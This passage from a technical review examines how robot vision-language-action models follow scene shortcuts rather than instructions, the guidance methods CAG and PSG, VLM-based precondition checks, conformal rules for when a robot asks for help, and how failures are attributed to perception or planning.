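Zhou and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and don't report how often they occurred. Later measurements suggest that VLAs don't ignore the text completely. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO's Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. But when they replaced only the nouns with random ones, π0.5 still completed the original task 96.6% of the time, so the object's name had almost no effect even though it was the most important part of the instruction.

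Zhou and colleagues found that success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the target object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps familiar scenes but replaces the original instruction with another that the robot could carry out. π0.5's gripper touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the original task in 65.6%. The model completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the original one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7% of trials.

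The familiar object causes some of these failures. When the researchers removed it from one group of scenes, three models touched the requested object 64.4% of the time on average, up from 39.0%.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that uses a red object and a blue one, one above the other, to separate the effect of words from the effect of places. The models learned colour instructions in one layout and position instructions in the other, and the researchers then swapped the pairings. All the movements were familiar, and a random choice would be right half the time.

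| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored only 5%. A model that ignored the colour words would be right about half the time, so the words must have influenced the arm. The red object had been at the bottom during training, and the model still moved the arm down for "red" after the objects had swapped places, which is an instruction shortcut. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, and π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object.

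Zhang and colleagues compared six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. A model could take either of two shortcuts, going to where the original task's target was or to where the requested object usually was in training. Moving the target while keeping the instruction can't separate these shortcuts, because both lead to the target's old place. They therefore also kept the scene and requested a different object, choosing scenes in which the two shortcuts led to different places and the requested object was in neither.

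| Model | Original task's target | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene, while the π models mostly followed the instruction but went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. LIBERO's Object tasks use only two target positions, so the original target now often stands in that place. Some of the π0.5 grasps that other studies attribute to the scene may therefore come from the instruction.

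### When attention finds the object but the arm doesn't

A VLA represents image patches, words and planned movements as tokens. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others, so an engineer can check which image patches contribute most to the tokens for "wine bottle".

When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention from an object's name to its new position averaged 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and 0.8 times in π0. Yet π0.5's gripper first closed on the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials and at the old position in 121. The other five models went to the old position in 796 of 800 trials.

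The researchers blocked parts of the model and measured the change in behaviour, because attention weights don't show what controls the arm. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the image route, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the movement tokens. On the direct route, it passes straight from the instruction to the movement tokens.

| π0.5, with the target moved | Reached the target | Closed at the old place |
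|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 of 200 | 119 |
| Image route blocked | 0 of 200 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 of 200 | 61 |

The first row shows 29 instead of about 42 because this stricter count leaves out targets that had moved to a place used in another training task. π0.5 does use the image, since blocking the image route eliminated the successes. But the direct route often overrides the image, since successes more than doubled when that route was blocked.

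With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Both routes lead to the same target in those scenes, so training on them does little to favor the route that depends on the image.

### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), strengthens the effect of the instruction without retraining the VLA:

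1. The VLA predicts a short series of movements from the image and the instruction, $a_{cond}$.
2. A second prediction, $a_{uncond}$, uses the image alone. It can come from the same VLA without the instruction, or from a separate model trained without language.
3. The software enlarges the difference between the two:

$$a_{CAG} = a_{uncond} + \omega\,(a_{cond} - a_{uncond})$$

Suppose the cleaning fluid is at 0 cm along the counter and the water is at 12 cm. Given only the image, the model would reach for 0 cm, and given the instruction too, it would reach for 8 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the arm goes to 0 + 1.5 × 8 = 12 cm. With $\omega = 3$, it would go to 24 cm and miss, which fits the researchers' finding that too much guidance makes movements less accurate.

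On LIBERO-CF, CAG raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% using the same model twice, and to 46.3% using a separate image-only model. Success rose from 13.2% to 16.8% and 21.7%, respectively, so most trials still failed. Each prediction took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the separate model roughly doubled the memory needed.

CAG helps when the scene biases the arm toward the wrong action and the instruction corrects it. If the instruction itself leads the model to reach for an object's old location, CAG strengthens that error too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 reached a moved can of soup in 21 of 50 trials without CAG and in only 5 with it. Most of the other grasps went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

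### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Zhang and colleagues' method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes separately. π0.5 produces movements by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several small steps. At each step, the model calculates an adjustment $v$, called a velocity. PSG changes this calculation as follows:

1. It calculates $v$ normally.
2. It calculates $v$ again while preventing the main camera's image tokens from using the names in the instruction. The difference from the normal result is the grounding effect, $v_g$.
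3. It calculates $v$ a third time while preventing the movement tokens from using the instruction directly. The difference from the normal result is the direct effect, $v_d$.
4. It strengthens the first effect and removes the second, using

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. The command that opens and closes the gripper stays the same.

In this invented example, positive numbers represent arm movement towards the water, and negative numbers represent movement towards the water's old position, where the cleaning fluid is now. The value is 0 with the image alone, the grounding effect is +0.2, and the direct effect is −1.2.

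| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged VLA | 0 + 0.2 − 1.2 | −1.0 |
| CAG | 0 + 1.5 × (−1.0 − 0) | −1.5 |
| PSG | −1.0 + 5 × 0.2 − 1 × (−1.2) | +1.2 |

CAG sends the arm more strongly towards the cleaning fluid, while PSG turns it towards the water. The measured results for π0.5 show the same difference:

| Test | Unchanged | CAG | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, reached target (Object tasks) | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
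| Moved objects, completed task (Object tasks) | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Original LIBERO, completed task | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| LIBERO-CF, reached target | 17.7% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| LIBERO-CF, completed task | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |

The LIBERO-CF rates are lower than Fang and colleagues' partly because "reached" here means the gripper first closed on the target, and the average leaves out the long tasks. The researchers chose $a$ and $b$ using some of the tasks in the main test. On moved-object trials whose tasks and starting arrangements were not used in that selection, PSG still raised the rate of reaching the target from 18.2% to 42.5%.

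PSG can strengthen only grounding that the model already has. It didn't help π0.5 reach a moved bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name drew little of the model's attention to the right object. π0 with PSG reached the target in 6 of 500 trials and completed none of the tasks. A home robot using PSG would still often reach for the wrong bottle after someone had moved the water. PSG also increased the time per prediction from 0.16 to about 0.25 seconds.

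### Evidence from real robots

Shortcuts also occur outside simulation. Jiang and colleagues trained two VLAs on six real tabletop scenes and then asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the new task in 5.8% of trials and the old one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the rates were 3.3% and 90.8%.

Fang and colleagues got more varied results with π0.5 on a real arm. In each scene they trained it on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one demonstration of each alternative, then ran ten trials per instruction. After training mainly on a can of Coke, the robot reached for the Sprite in all ten trials when asked for it, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. After training mainly on the middle of three identical cups, it took the middle cup in eight trials when asked for the left one and in seven when asked for the right one. CAG reduced these errors only to seven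 and five.

In a simple task, π0.5 could tell cans of the same shape apart by their appearance. When it also had to move a cup and pour from the requested can, it used the Coke by mistake more often. So a robot that picks up the right bottle when asked might still choose the wrong one during a longer task.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* also reports real-robot tests with missing objects, but gives no success rates. A π0.5 robot was trained on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When the lemon was missing, it grasped another object or closed its gripper on air. When told to pack all the fruit with the mangosteen missing, it packed the lemon and then reached for the mangosteen's usual place.

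These experiments show that the simulator doesn't cause the shortcuts, but they don't show how common shortcuts would be in a home. The models trained on a few fixed scenes, often with one dominant task, which encourages shortcuts. PSG's published results come only from simulated benchmarks, so its benefit on a real robot is unknown.

### Whether more data solves the problem

A few demonstrations of other tasks can help considerably. Fang and colleagues tested four alternative tasks on the real arm, with ten trials each:

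| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Broader training before fine-tuning on specific tasks also seems to help. π0.5 was trained on a wider mixture of robot and other data than π0, and its attention followed moved objects even before training on LIBERO. But the two models differ in other ways, and π0.5 still usually moved to the object's old position.

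Giving each scene many tasks doesn't necessarily remove the instruction shortcut. Guo and colleagues trained nine models on scenes with up to 16 tasks each, raising scene entropy to 3.78 bits. In scenes with similar objects, where instructions used phrases such as "to the left of", π0.5 chose correctly 99.1% of the time in familiar layouts. Its score fell to 16.0% without instructions, so it could no longer rely on the scene alone. But swapping the objects' positions lowered π0.5's score from 99.1% to 45.5%, and π0's from 98.2% to zero.

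In scenes where colour, size and shape identified the object, both models scored 77.5% after a swap. Larger vision-language models, extra question-answering data and guidance similar to CAG didn't close the gap with familiar layouts. The training set had only 3,750 demonstrations, so the result may not apply to a model trained on far more varied data. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7's developers report better instruction following with more diverse data, but under different conditions.

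Researchers need tests like these to find out whether more data has solved the problem. They can't tell from an ordinary LIBERO score, since even a model without robot pre-training reached 97.4% in *Unmasking the Illusion*.

### What an engineer can inspect

A symbolic plan lets an engineer check the chosen object in the world state before the arm moves. With a VLA, the engineer has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence:

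| What the engineer examines | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the object's name | Whether the name is linked to the right part of the image | Where the arm will go |
| Linear probe | Whether the model's internal values identify the requested object | Whether the model uses that information |
| Blocking a route | Whether the image or the direct instruction drives the movement | Whether the next movement will be correct |
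| Swapping objects or changing the request | Which object the robot actually chooses | Why it chose that object |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values. Jiang and colleagues used probes to identify the requested object with high accuracy, even though the robot usually picked up another one. A probe could succeed because the model has stored the word "water", even if it hasn't located the water in the image.

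The same wrong movement can also have different causes. π0 and π0.5 both tend to return to a moved object's old place, but only π0.5's attention usually follows the object. PSG can therefore help π0.5, while π0 probably needs further training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a similar difference between models given misleading visual cues. In early layers, the cues shift the models' internal values for movement towards the shortcut, and only some models correct this in later layers.

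Adding a symbolic planner above a VLA doesn't reveal which target the VLA has chosen. Even when the plan and the world state are both correct, a VLA that receives only the text of the step can reach for the object's old position. Giving the VLA the position recorded in the world state, or using a conventional grasping skill that requires it, would at least connect the movement to information the engineer can check.

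## Checking the plan against the scene during execution

A robot that reaches for the water bottle is relying on facts it recorded earlier, and it can test some of them as it works. Before each step, software tests the preconditions against a new camera image. After the step, it tests the effects. For `pick(water_bottle)`, it might ask a VLM whether the bottle is on the counter and, after the grasp, whether the robot is holding it. If an answer differs from what the plan requires, the robot can respond in four ways:

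| Response | When it makes sense | At the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | The view is poor and another one costs little | Glare hides the bottle, so the robot moves to the side |
| Replan | Good evidence shows that the scene has changed | The bottle is now on the dining table |
| Ask | Only the person can settle the question | Two bottles fit the request |
| Stop | Going on could do harm | The robot is holding a bottle with unknown contents |

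Stopping here means pausing the task, which is separate from the safety-rated stop that halts the motors.

The loop tests only the predicates written into the actions. A bottle of cleaning fluid can meet all three preconditions given earlier for `pick(b)`. The loop can catch this mistake only if an engineer adds `contains(b, water)` as a precondition, for example to `hand_over(b)`.

### Checking after a step or before it

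Inner Monologue, a system from 2022, was an early version of this loop. During the task, it adds short reports to the language model's prompt on whether the last skill succeeded, which objects are in view, and how a person answered a question. The model can then retry a failed grasp or choose another object. This feedback substantially increased the share of instructions the robot completed, without further training of the model.

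Detecting a failure after a step can be too late, because some mistakes, such as pouring wine over a salad, can't be undone. The system in *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the scene before each subtask. It builds a scene graph from the current RGB-D image and compares it with graphs from earlier successful attempts at the same subtask. The similarity score averages how closely the graphs match in their objects, their relations and the number of relations each object has. If no stored graph scores at least 0.9, GPT-4o receives descriptions of the current scene and a stored one, explains what might go wrong, and revises the plan.

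They tested this in a household simulator, in scenarios designed to lead to irreversible failures.

| When the robot replans | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 84.6 s |
| After the whole task | 20% | 151.0 s |
| After a failed subtask | 30% | 133.9 s |
| Before a subtask | 70% | 109.2 s |

The choice of scenarios favours early checks, but the result shows how they can help when a mistake can't be undone. In a wider test, the method detected failures in 94 of 100 scenarios. All 100 contained a failure, so the test doesn't measure how often the robot would interrupt a task that was going well.

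Averaging over the whole scene can also miss a single dangerous object. Suppose a stored graph has ten objects and ten relations, and someone has replaced the water with cleaning fluid. If the software pairs the two bottles and their embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, the object score is 0.99 and the other two scores are 1. The average is 0.997, so the robot continues. Two extra mugs on the counter would lower the object and relation scores to 10/12 each and the average to at most 0.89, which would trigger replanning. Checking the objects named in the next step would work better in this case.

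*Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (Naeem, Melnik and Beetz, 2025) uses a richer record of the scene called a semantic digital twin. This is a virtual copy of a place that also stores what each object can do and how it responds to actions. The entry for a bottle records that a robot can pick it up, fill it or break it, and that it fills with water under a running tap. When an action fails, the software lists the valid actions for the objects involved, leaves out attempts that have already failed, and has a language model choose from the rest.

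The system completed all 14 simulated household tasks the researchers selected. Nine tasks included at least one failed action, and one failure, involving a bottle of wine, took four attempts to resolve. The twin came from the simulator's own data, so these results don't include camera errors. Recovery starts only when an action fails or the final state misses the goal, so a wrong label in the twin wouldn't trigger it.

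### Asking about one predicate at a time

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a VLM. In the first, a conventional planner writes the plan, and the VLM answers yes-or-no questions about its predicates, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" If an answer doesn't match the plan, the VLM rechecks all the visible predicates and the planner makes a new plan. In the second, the VLM receives the image and the goal and chooses the actions itself.

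The benchmark has 75 tasks in Blocksworld, where the agent stacks coloured blocks in full view, and 75 in a simulated home, where much of the scene is out of sight. The figures are averages for five open models, with four versions of each approach.

| Role of the VLM | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions for a planner | 46% | 5% |
| Plans directly | 9% | 34% |

Checking predicates worked better where the answers were reliable. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were nearly always right about which block was on or beside another. Household questions were much harder. GPT-5.2, tested for comparison, was right about whether the robot was holding something in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on task difficulty. The range was 53% to 59% for whether something was open and 42% to 63% for whether it was within reach, where guessing would give 50%.

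The direct planners' lead in the household tasks may not come from seeing the scene better. When one model received blank images, its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household tasks. In the household tasks, the model could apparently rely on the text it received and on what usually works in a home, which is little help when an object it expects, such as a bottle, isn't there.

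Small error rates matter because a task can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can be enough to make it fail. If each answer is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through without a mistake is

$$0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$$

At 95% accuracy per answer, the chance of completing a task without a mistake is about 0.002. To complete nine tasks in ten without a mistake, the model would need about 99.9% accuracy. Fetching a bottle takes fewer answers. If `pick(water_bottle)` needs three answers before the grasp and three after it, 99% accuracy gives a 94% chance that all six are right.

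Errors in a real scene aren't independent, because the software checks the same objects repeatedly. When errors cluster, more tasks are free of them than the formula predicts, but the errors are harder to correct by repeating the check.

### Deciding when to ask a person

A robot that asks about everything is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces one called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers and controls how often the set leaves out the right one.

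1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. Before using the robot, engineers collect $N$ scenarios with known right answers. For each, they calculate $\kappa = 1 - \text{score of the right answer}$, so a high $\kappa$ means that the model gave the right answer little support.
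4. They sort these values from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate they will accept. They call this value $\hat{q}$.
5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a score of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 scenarios and an accepted failure rate of 15%, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st value. Suppose it is 0.80, so the software keeps options that score at least 0.20. These are invented scores for three versions of the counter:

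| Scene text the model receives | Scores | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two water bottles | Left 0.50, right 0.42 | 2 | The robot asks which one |
| One water bottle | 0.93 | 1 | It brings the water |
| Cleaning fluid, listed as a water bottle | 0.93 | 1 | It brings the cleaning fluid |

The set is guaranteed to contain the right option in at least $1-\epsilon$ of new scenarios. If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan is right at least that often. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the random choice of the 400 scenarios. For plans with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score in each sequence.

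The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. A worse model only makes the system ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the system using PaLM 2 produced correct plans in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, it also produced correct plans in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%.

The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If engineers calibrated the robot in kitchens that always had water, the guarantee does not cover a kitchen without any. It is also an average over all requests. If one request in twenty involves an unlabelled bottle, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet an 85% success target.

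The third row of the table shows a more basic limit, which Ren and colleagues name as the main one in their work. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen test with PaLM 2, 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. Without help, 62% of plans were correct and the robot completed 51% of tasks, so asking was still a large improvement.

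### Finding out what is ambiguous

KnowNo detects uncertainty about which option to choose but doesn't look for its cause in the scene. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-CoT, in which a language model searches a scene graph before it acts. If a person asks for water, the model might request every "bottle" node and then each node's relations. If it finds no match, it reports that the object is missing, and if it finds several, it asks which one the person means.

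The researchers tested it in a tabletop simulation, with 100 trials for each kind of ambiguity. They also gave Inner Monologue's method the option to ask. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Problem | Inner Monologue: noticed | Inner Monologue: completed | SG-CoT: noticed | SG-CoT: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 81% | 48% | 96% | 86% |
| Several objects fit | 70% | 62% | 77% | 51% |
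| Vague instruction | 95% | 93% | 99% | 98% |

SG-CoT did much better with missing objects, such as when the counter holds only cleaning fluid. When several objects fit the request, it detected the ambiguity more often than Inner Monologue but completed fewer tasks. A trial ended in failure if the model asked a question but gave the wrong reason for the ambiguity, which may explain some of the difference.

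Overall success fell from 78% to 39% when the model received the whole graph at once instead of searching it step by step. But the search can't correct the graph, and the researchers warn that the VLM building it can invent relations in real scenes.

### When the checker repeats the mistake

A second check helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. Let $A$ be the event that the original label is wrong and $B$ the event that the checker accepts it. The chance that a wrong label gets through is

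$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose the camera software labels the cleaning fluid as water 5% of the time, and the checker has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, a wrong label gets through in 0.25% of cases. If the checker uses the same camera and model and repeats 80% of the errors, the figure is 4%, so the check catches only one in five wrong labels.

*ViPlan* provides indirect evidence that models repeat their mistakes. In the failures that Merler and colleagues examined, a VLM that misjudged a precondition kept misjudging it at later steps. A false "no" blocked an action the task needed and left the planner at a dead end, while a false "yes" led to repeated attempts at an impossible action, such as opening a window that was already open. Adding the failed attempt and the earlier answers to the prompt barely helped. Success stayed at 47% in Blocksworld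 and rose from 4% to 5% in the household tasks. The simulator rejected impossible actions without changing anything, whereas a real arm might have pushed against the window.

Using another model to check the same image removes only some of the shared errors. GPT-5.5's checks of SAM 3, described earlier, made the results worse in misleading settings.

Weight can distinguish some liquids that look alike. Half a litre of water weighs 500 g and the same amount of isopropyl alcohol about 390 g, so a robot that knows the volume can tell them apart by lifting the bottle. But a cleaner that is mostly water weighs nearly the same as water. Touch can confirm that the gripper is holding a bottle, and perhaps that it has a spray trigger, but it can't distinguish two clear liquids in similar bottles. A barcode identifies the product without relying on its general appearance.

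Suppose the camera gives a 90% chance that the bottle holds water, and the robot needs more than 99% to hand it over. With these invented pass rates, Bayes' rule gives the chance after each check:

| Second check | Passes if water | Passes if cleaning fluid | Chance of water after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same camera and model | 95% | 80% | 91.4% |
| Weight, water-based cleaner | 95% | 90% | 90.5% |
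| Weight, alcohol-based cleaner | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Barcode for bottled water | 90% | 1% | 99.9% |

Only the last two reach the threshold. The barcode figure also holds only if people rarely refill bottles. If someone has poured cleaning fluid into an empty water bottle, the refill makes the shape, the printed label and the barcode all misleading, so reading the barcode adds no independent evidence. An unbroken seal on the cap would rule out most refills. If the seal is broken, the robot should treat the contents as unknown and ask the person what is in the bottle before handing it over as water.

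## Telling grounding errors from planning errors

When a robot fails to bring the water, an engineer has to decide whether to work on its perception or its planner. The engineer often can't tell from the outcome alone, because one failed task can have several causes.

Suppose the detector labels the cleaning fluid "water", and the plan goes from `pick` to `hand_over` without a barcode check. Either a correct label or a barcode check would have prevented the mistake, so counting only one of the two errors as the cause would be arbitrary.

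In another case, the record puts the water bottle 25 cm too far back, and the plan has the robot pick up the bottle while still holding a mug. The task succeeds only after the engineer corrects both errors, because the gripper is still full if only the position is corrected, and it closes on air if only the plan is corrected.

### Four methods of assigning a cause

In human labelling, a person watches a recording, reads the robot's log and picks a cause from a list. People can recognise causes that nobody anticipated, but they may disagree. Suppose two people label the same 100 failures, and each attributes 80 to planning and 20 to perception. They agree on 80 of the 100, but chance alone would produce agreement on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

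$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these labels are much less reliable than a reader might assume from "80% agreement".

A program with fixed rules checks the log against each rule in order and assigns the label of the first one that matches. The same log always gets the same label, but changing the order of the rules can change the label.

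An engineer can also follow the chain from camera to movement and attribute the failure to the earliest fault that prevents the robot from completing the task. Perception usually comes before planning, so this method tends to attribute the failure to perception when both are wrong.

In the replacement method, an engineer replaces one component's output with the correct output (the ground truth), usually taken from a simulator, and reruns the task. If the task now succeeds, that component's error was a cause of the failure.

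The four methods can give different answers for the robot with the mug:

| Method | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| Human labelling | Probably planning, because the mug is easy to see in the recording |
| Fixed rules | Planning if the program checks for a full gripper first, perception if it checks the position first |
| Earliest fault | Perception, because the false position comes before the plan |
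| Replacement | Neither component alone, but both together |

### Dividing the credit between perception and planning

With enough tasks, the replacement method can also show how much each component contributes. These success rates are invented:

| Perception | Plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| As built | As built | 40% |
| True | As built | 65% |
| As built | True | 50% |
| True | True | 90% |

If the engineer replaces perception first, success rises from 40% to 65%, so perception gets 25 points of credit. Replacing the plan as well raises success to 90%, so planning also gets 25 points. If the engineer replaces the plan first, planning gets 10 points (from 40% to 50%) and perception gets 40 (from 50% to 90%). Depending on the order, the two components look equally important or perception looks four times as important as planning.

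Averaging the two orders removes this dependence:

$$\text{perception} = \frac{25 + 40}{2} = 32.5 \qquad \text{planning} = \frac{25 + 10}{2} = 17.5$$

This average is called the Shapley value, and game theorists use it to divide a group's gains among its members. The two values add up to the total improvement of 50 points. The remaining 10% of tasks fail for other reasons, such as a slippery bottle.

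The difference between the orders comes from tasks that need both repairs. Suppose there are 100 tasks, a replacement never spoils a success, and no task could be saved by either repair alone:

| Tasks | Number |
|---|---|
| Succeed as built | 40 |
| Need only true perception | 25 |
| Need only a true plan | 10 |
| Need both | 15 |
| Fail even with both | 10 |

The component that the engineer replaces second gets credit for all 15 tasks that need both repairs. The average splits these tasks equally. The earliest-fault method would assign all 15 to perception, giving perception 40 tasks and planning 10. An engineer who can make only one repair should compare the 25 and 10 points that each repair would add alone, because the averages include tasks that succeed only after both repairs.

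To test planning separately, the engineer needs to define the "true plan" as the best plan for the world state the robot recorded, including its errors. If the simulator instead generates a plan that contains the right bottle's identifier, that plan also corrects the grounding error, and the engineer will wrongly attribute the improvement to planning.

The order also matters in real results. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* compares several ways of planning from the same recorded state. The additions it tests include constraints that block any action whose preconditions don't hold and a search through alternative plans. With the model Qwen3.5-27B on household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, the success rate was 15.4% with neither addition, 32.3% with constraints alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both. The constraints therefore add 16.9 percentage points if they are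 added before search and 66.3 if they are added after it.

### What studies of failed tasks have found

*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 110 failures by GPT-4o, 60 from household planning and 50 from controlling a simulated robot arm. The model had to describe what it saw, explain its reasoning and then write a plan, and the paper matches each type of error to one of these stages. Perception accounted for 4% of errors in the household tasks and 33% in the arm tasks. Planning accounted for 55% and 44% respectively, and reasoning for most of the rest.

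The samples are small (4% of 60 failures is only two or three cases). SayCan's 65/35 split between language-model and affordance errors also comes from a small sample. The shares may differ for newer models.

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to a much larger set of failures. Nine VLMs controlled a simulated human body through commands such as "walk" and "turn". They had to find an object, walk to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The simulator carried out each command as half a second of movement and kept the body balanced, so a fall couldn't be mistaken for a bad decision. The best model, Gemini-3.1, completed all three stages in 16.8% of the episodes that included sitting.

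For each failure, a program compared the log with the simulator's own data, including the body's distance from the target, its contacts with objects and the number of target pixels in the image. It also used the model's description of what it saw. The causes varied by stage:

- The models failed to find the target in about 5,500 of 10,962 episodes. Poor exploration caused 38% of these failures. In another 23%, the target was in view but the model didn't report it, which the researchers count as a perception error.
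- In the other 5,473 episodes the models found the target, but in 3,706 of these they failed to reach it and stop. The researchers attribute only 9% of these failures to visual perception. In 30%, the model stopped too far away because it thought it had arrived, and in 20% it arrived without noticing.
- After reaching a seat, the models failed to sit on it in 513 of 726 episodes. In 58% of these failures, the body sat down where there was no seat.

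Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognising the target isn't the main problem. That fits Gemini-3.1, which reported the target in 93% of the episodes where it came into view. Claude-4.8 did so in only 59%, so recognition was a bigger problem for that model.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* assigns each failure to the earliest fault that prevents completion. In its system, a VLM explores the scene and records the objects and relations the task needs. The planner then uses that record for both the constraints and the search. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld.

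The system failed to acquire a correct state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. In another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the state was usable but the system didn't reach the goal. About 32 of the 36 failures in 1,002 runs therefore came from acquiring the state, for example when the VLM missed a fork that blended into a tabletop.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combined replacement with the earliest-fault rule. Their method, CanTest, tests agents that follow written instructions through simulated homes. It divides each agent into perception, memory, planning and decision, where "decision" means choosing the next movement. For each capability, an oracle supplies the expected output. CanTest then works as follows:

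1. It compares the agent's outputs with the oracles' outputs and marks every error in the failed run.
2. It replaces one wrong output at one moment with the oracle's output and lets the agent continue from there.
3. If the agent now succeeds, CanTest counts that error as a cause of the failure.
4. If several errors pass this test, it attributes the failure to the earliest.

This avoids blaming an early mistake that didn't affect the outcome. But each test corrects only one error, so CanTest can't identify a cause when a task needs two corrections, as in the example of the robot with the mug.

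To check the oracles, Chen and colleagues repaired the failures by replacing the outputs of the capability at fault. This worked in 84% to 86% of perception failures, 81% to 84% of memory failures, 86% to 90% of planning failures and 95% to 97% of decision failures, depending on the agent. However, CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only after such a replacement has already led to success, so the check is a better test of whether a repair works again than of whether CanTest found the right cause.

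CanTest also searches for instructions likely to cause failures, and gives less weight to capabilities that have already produced many. Its counts therefore don't show how often each capability fails in ordinary use. In the more informative comparison with random instructions, perception accounted for 25% to 30% of the attributed failures across the three agents.

### Why the shares disagree

The shares in this table are percentages of failures, not of all tasks.

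| Study and task | Failures | Share from perception or state acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, household | 60 | 4% |
| Yang and colleagues, robot arm | 50 | 33% |
| Siyao and colleagues, finding the target | about 5,500 | 23% |
| Siyao and colleagues, reaching the target | 3,706 | 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, random instructions | about 70 to 80 per agent | 25–30% |
| *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, VirtualHome | about 14 | 100% |
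| *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, ALFWorld | about 22 | about 82% |

The 4% and the 82% both come from household tasks in the same simulator, AI2-THOR. Part of the difference comes from the information the models received. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of possible actions that named the objects in the scene, and its "find" skill worked for any object that was present. The model hardly needed the images, completing 56.3% of the tasks with them and 58.0% without them. ViPlan's test with blank images gave a similar result for household tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the VLM had to discover the objects itself, so it had more chances to make perception errors.

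The shares of grounding and planning errors also depend on the quality of the planner. With constraints and search, few planning errors remain, so perception accounts for most of the failures. With identical perception (the same recorded states) but no constraints or search, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in only 15.4% of ALFWorld tasks, and most of those failures would count as planning errors.

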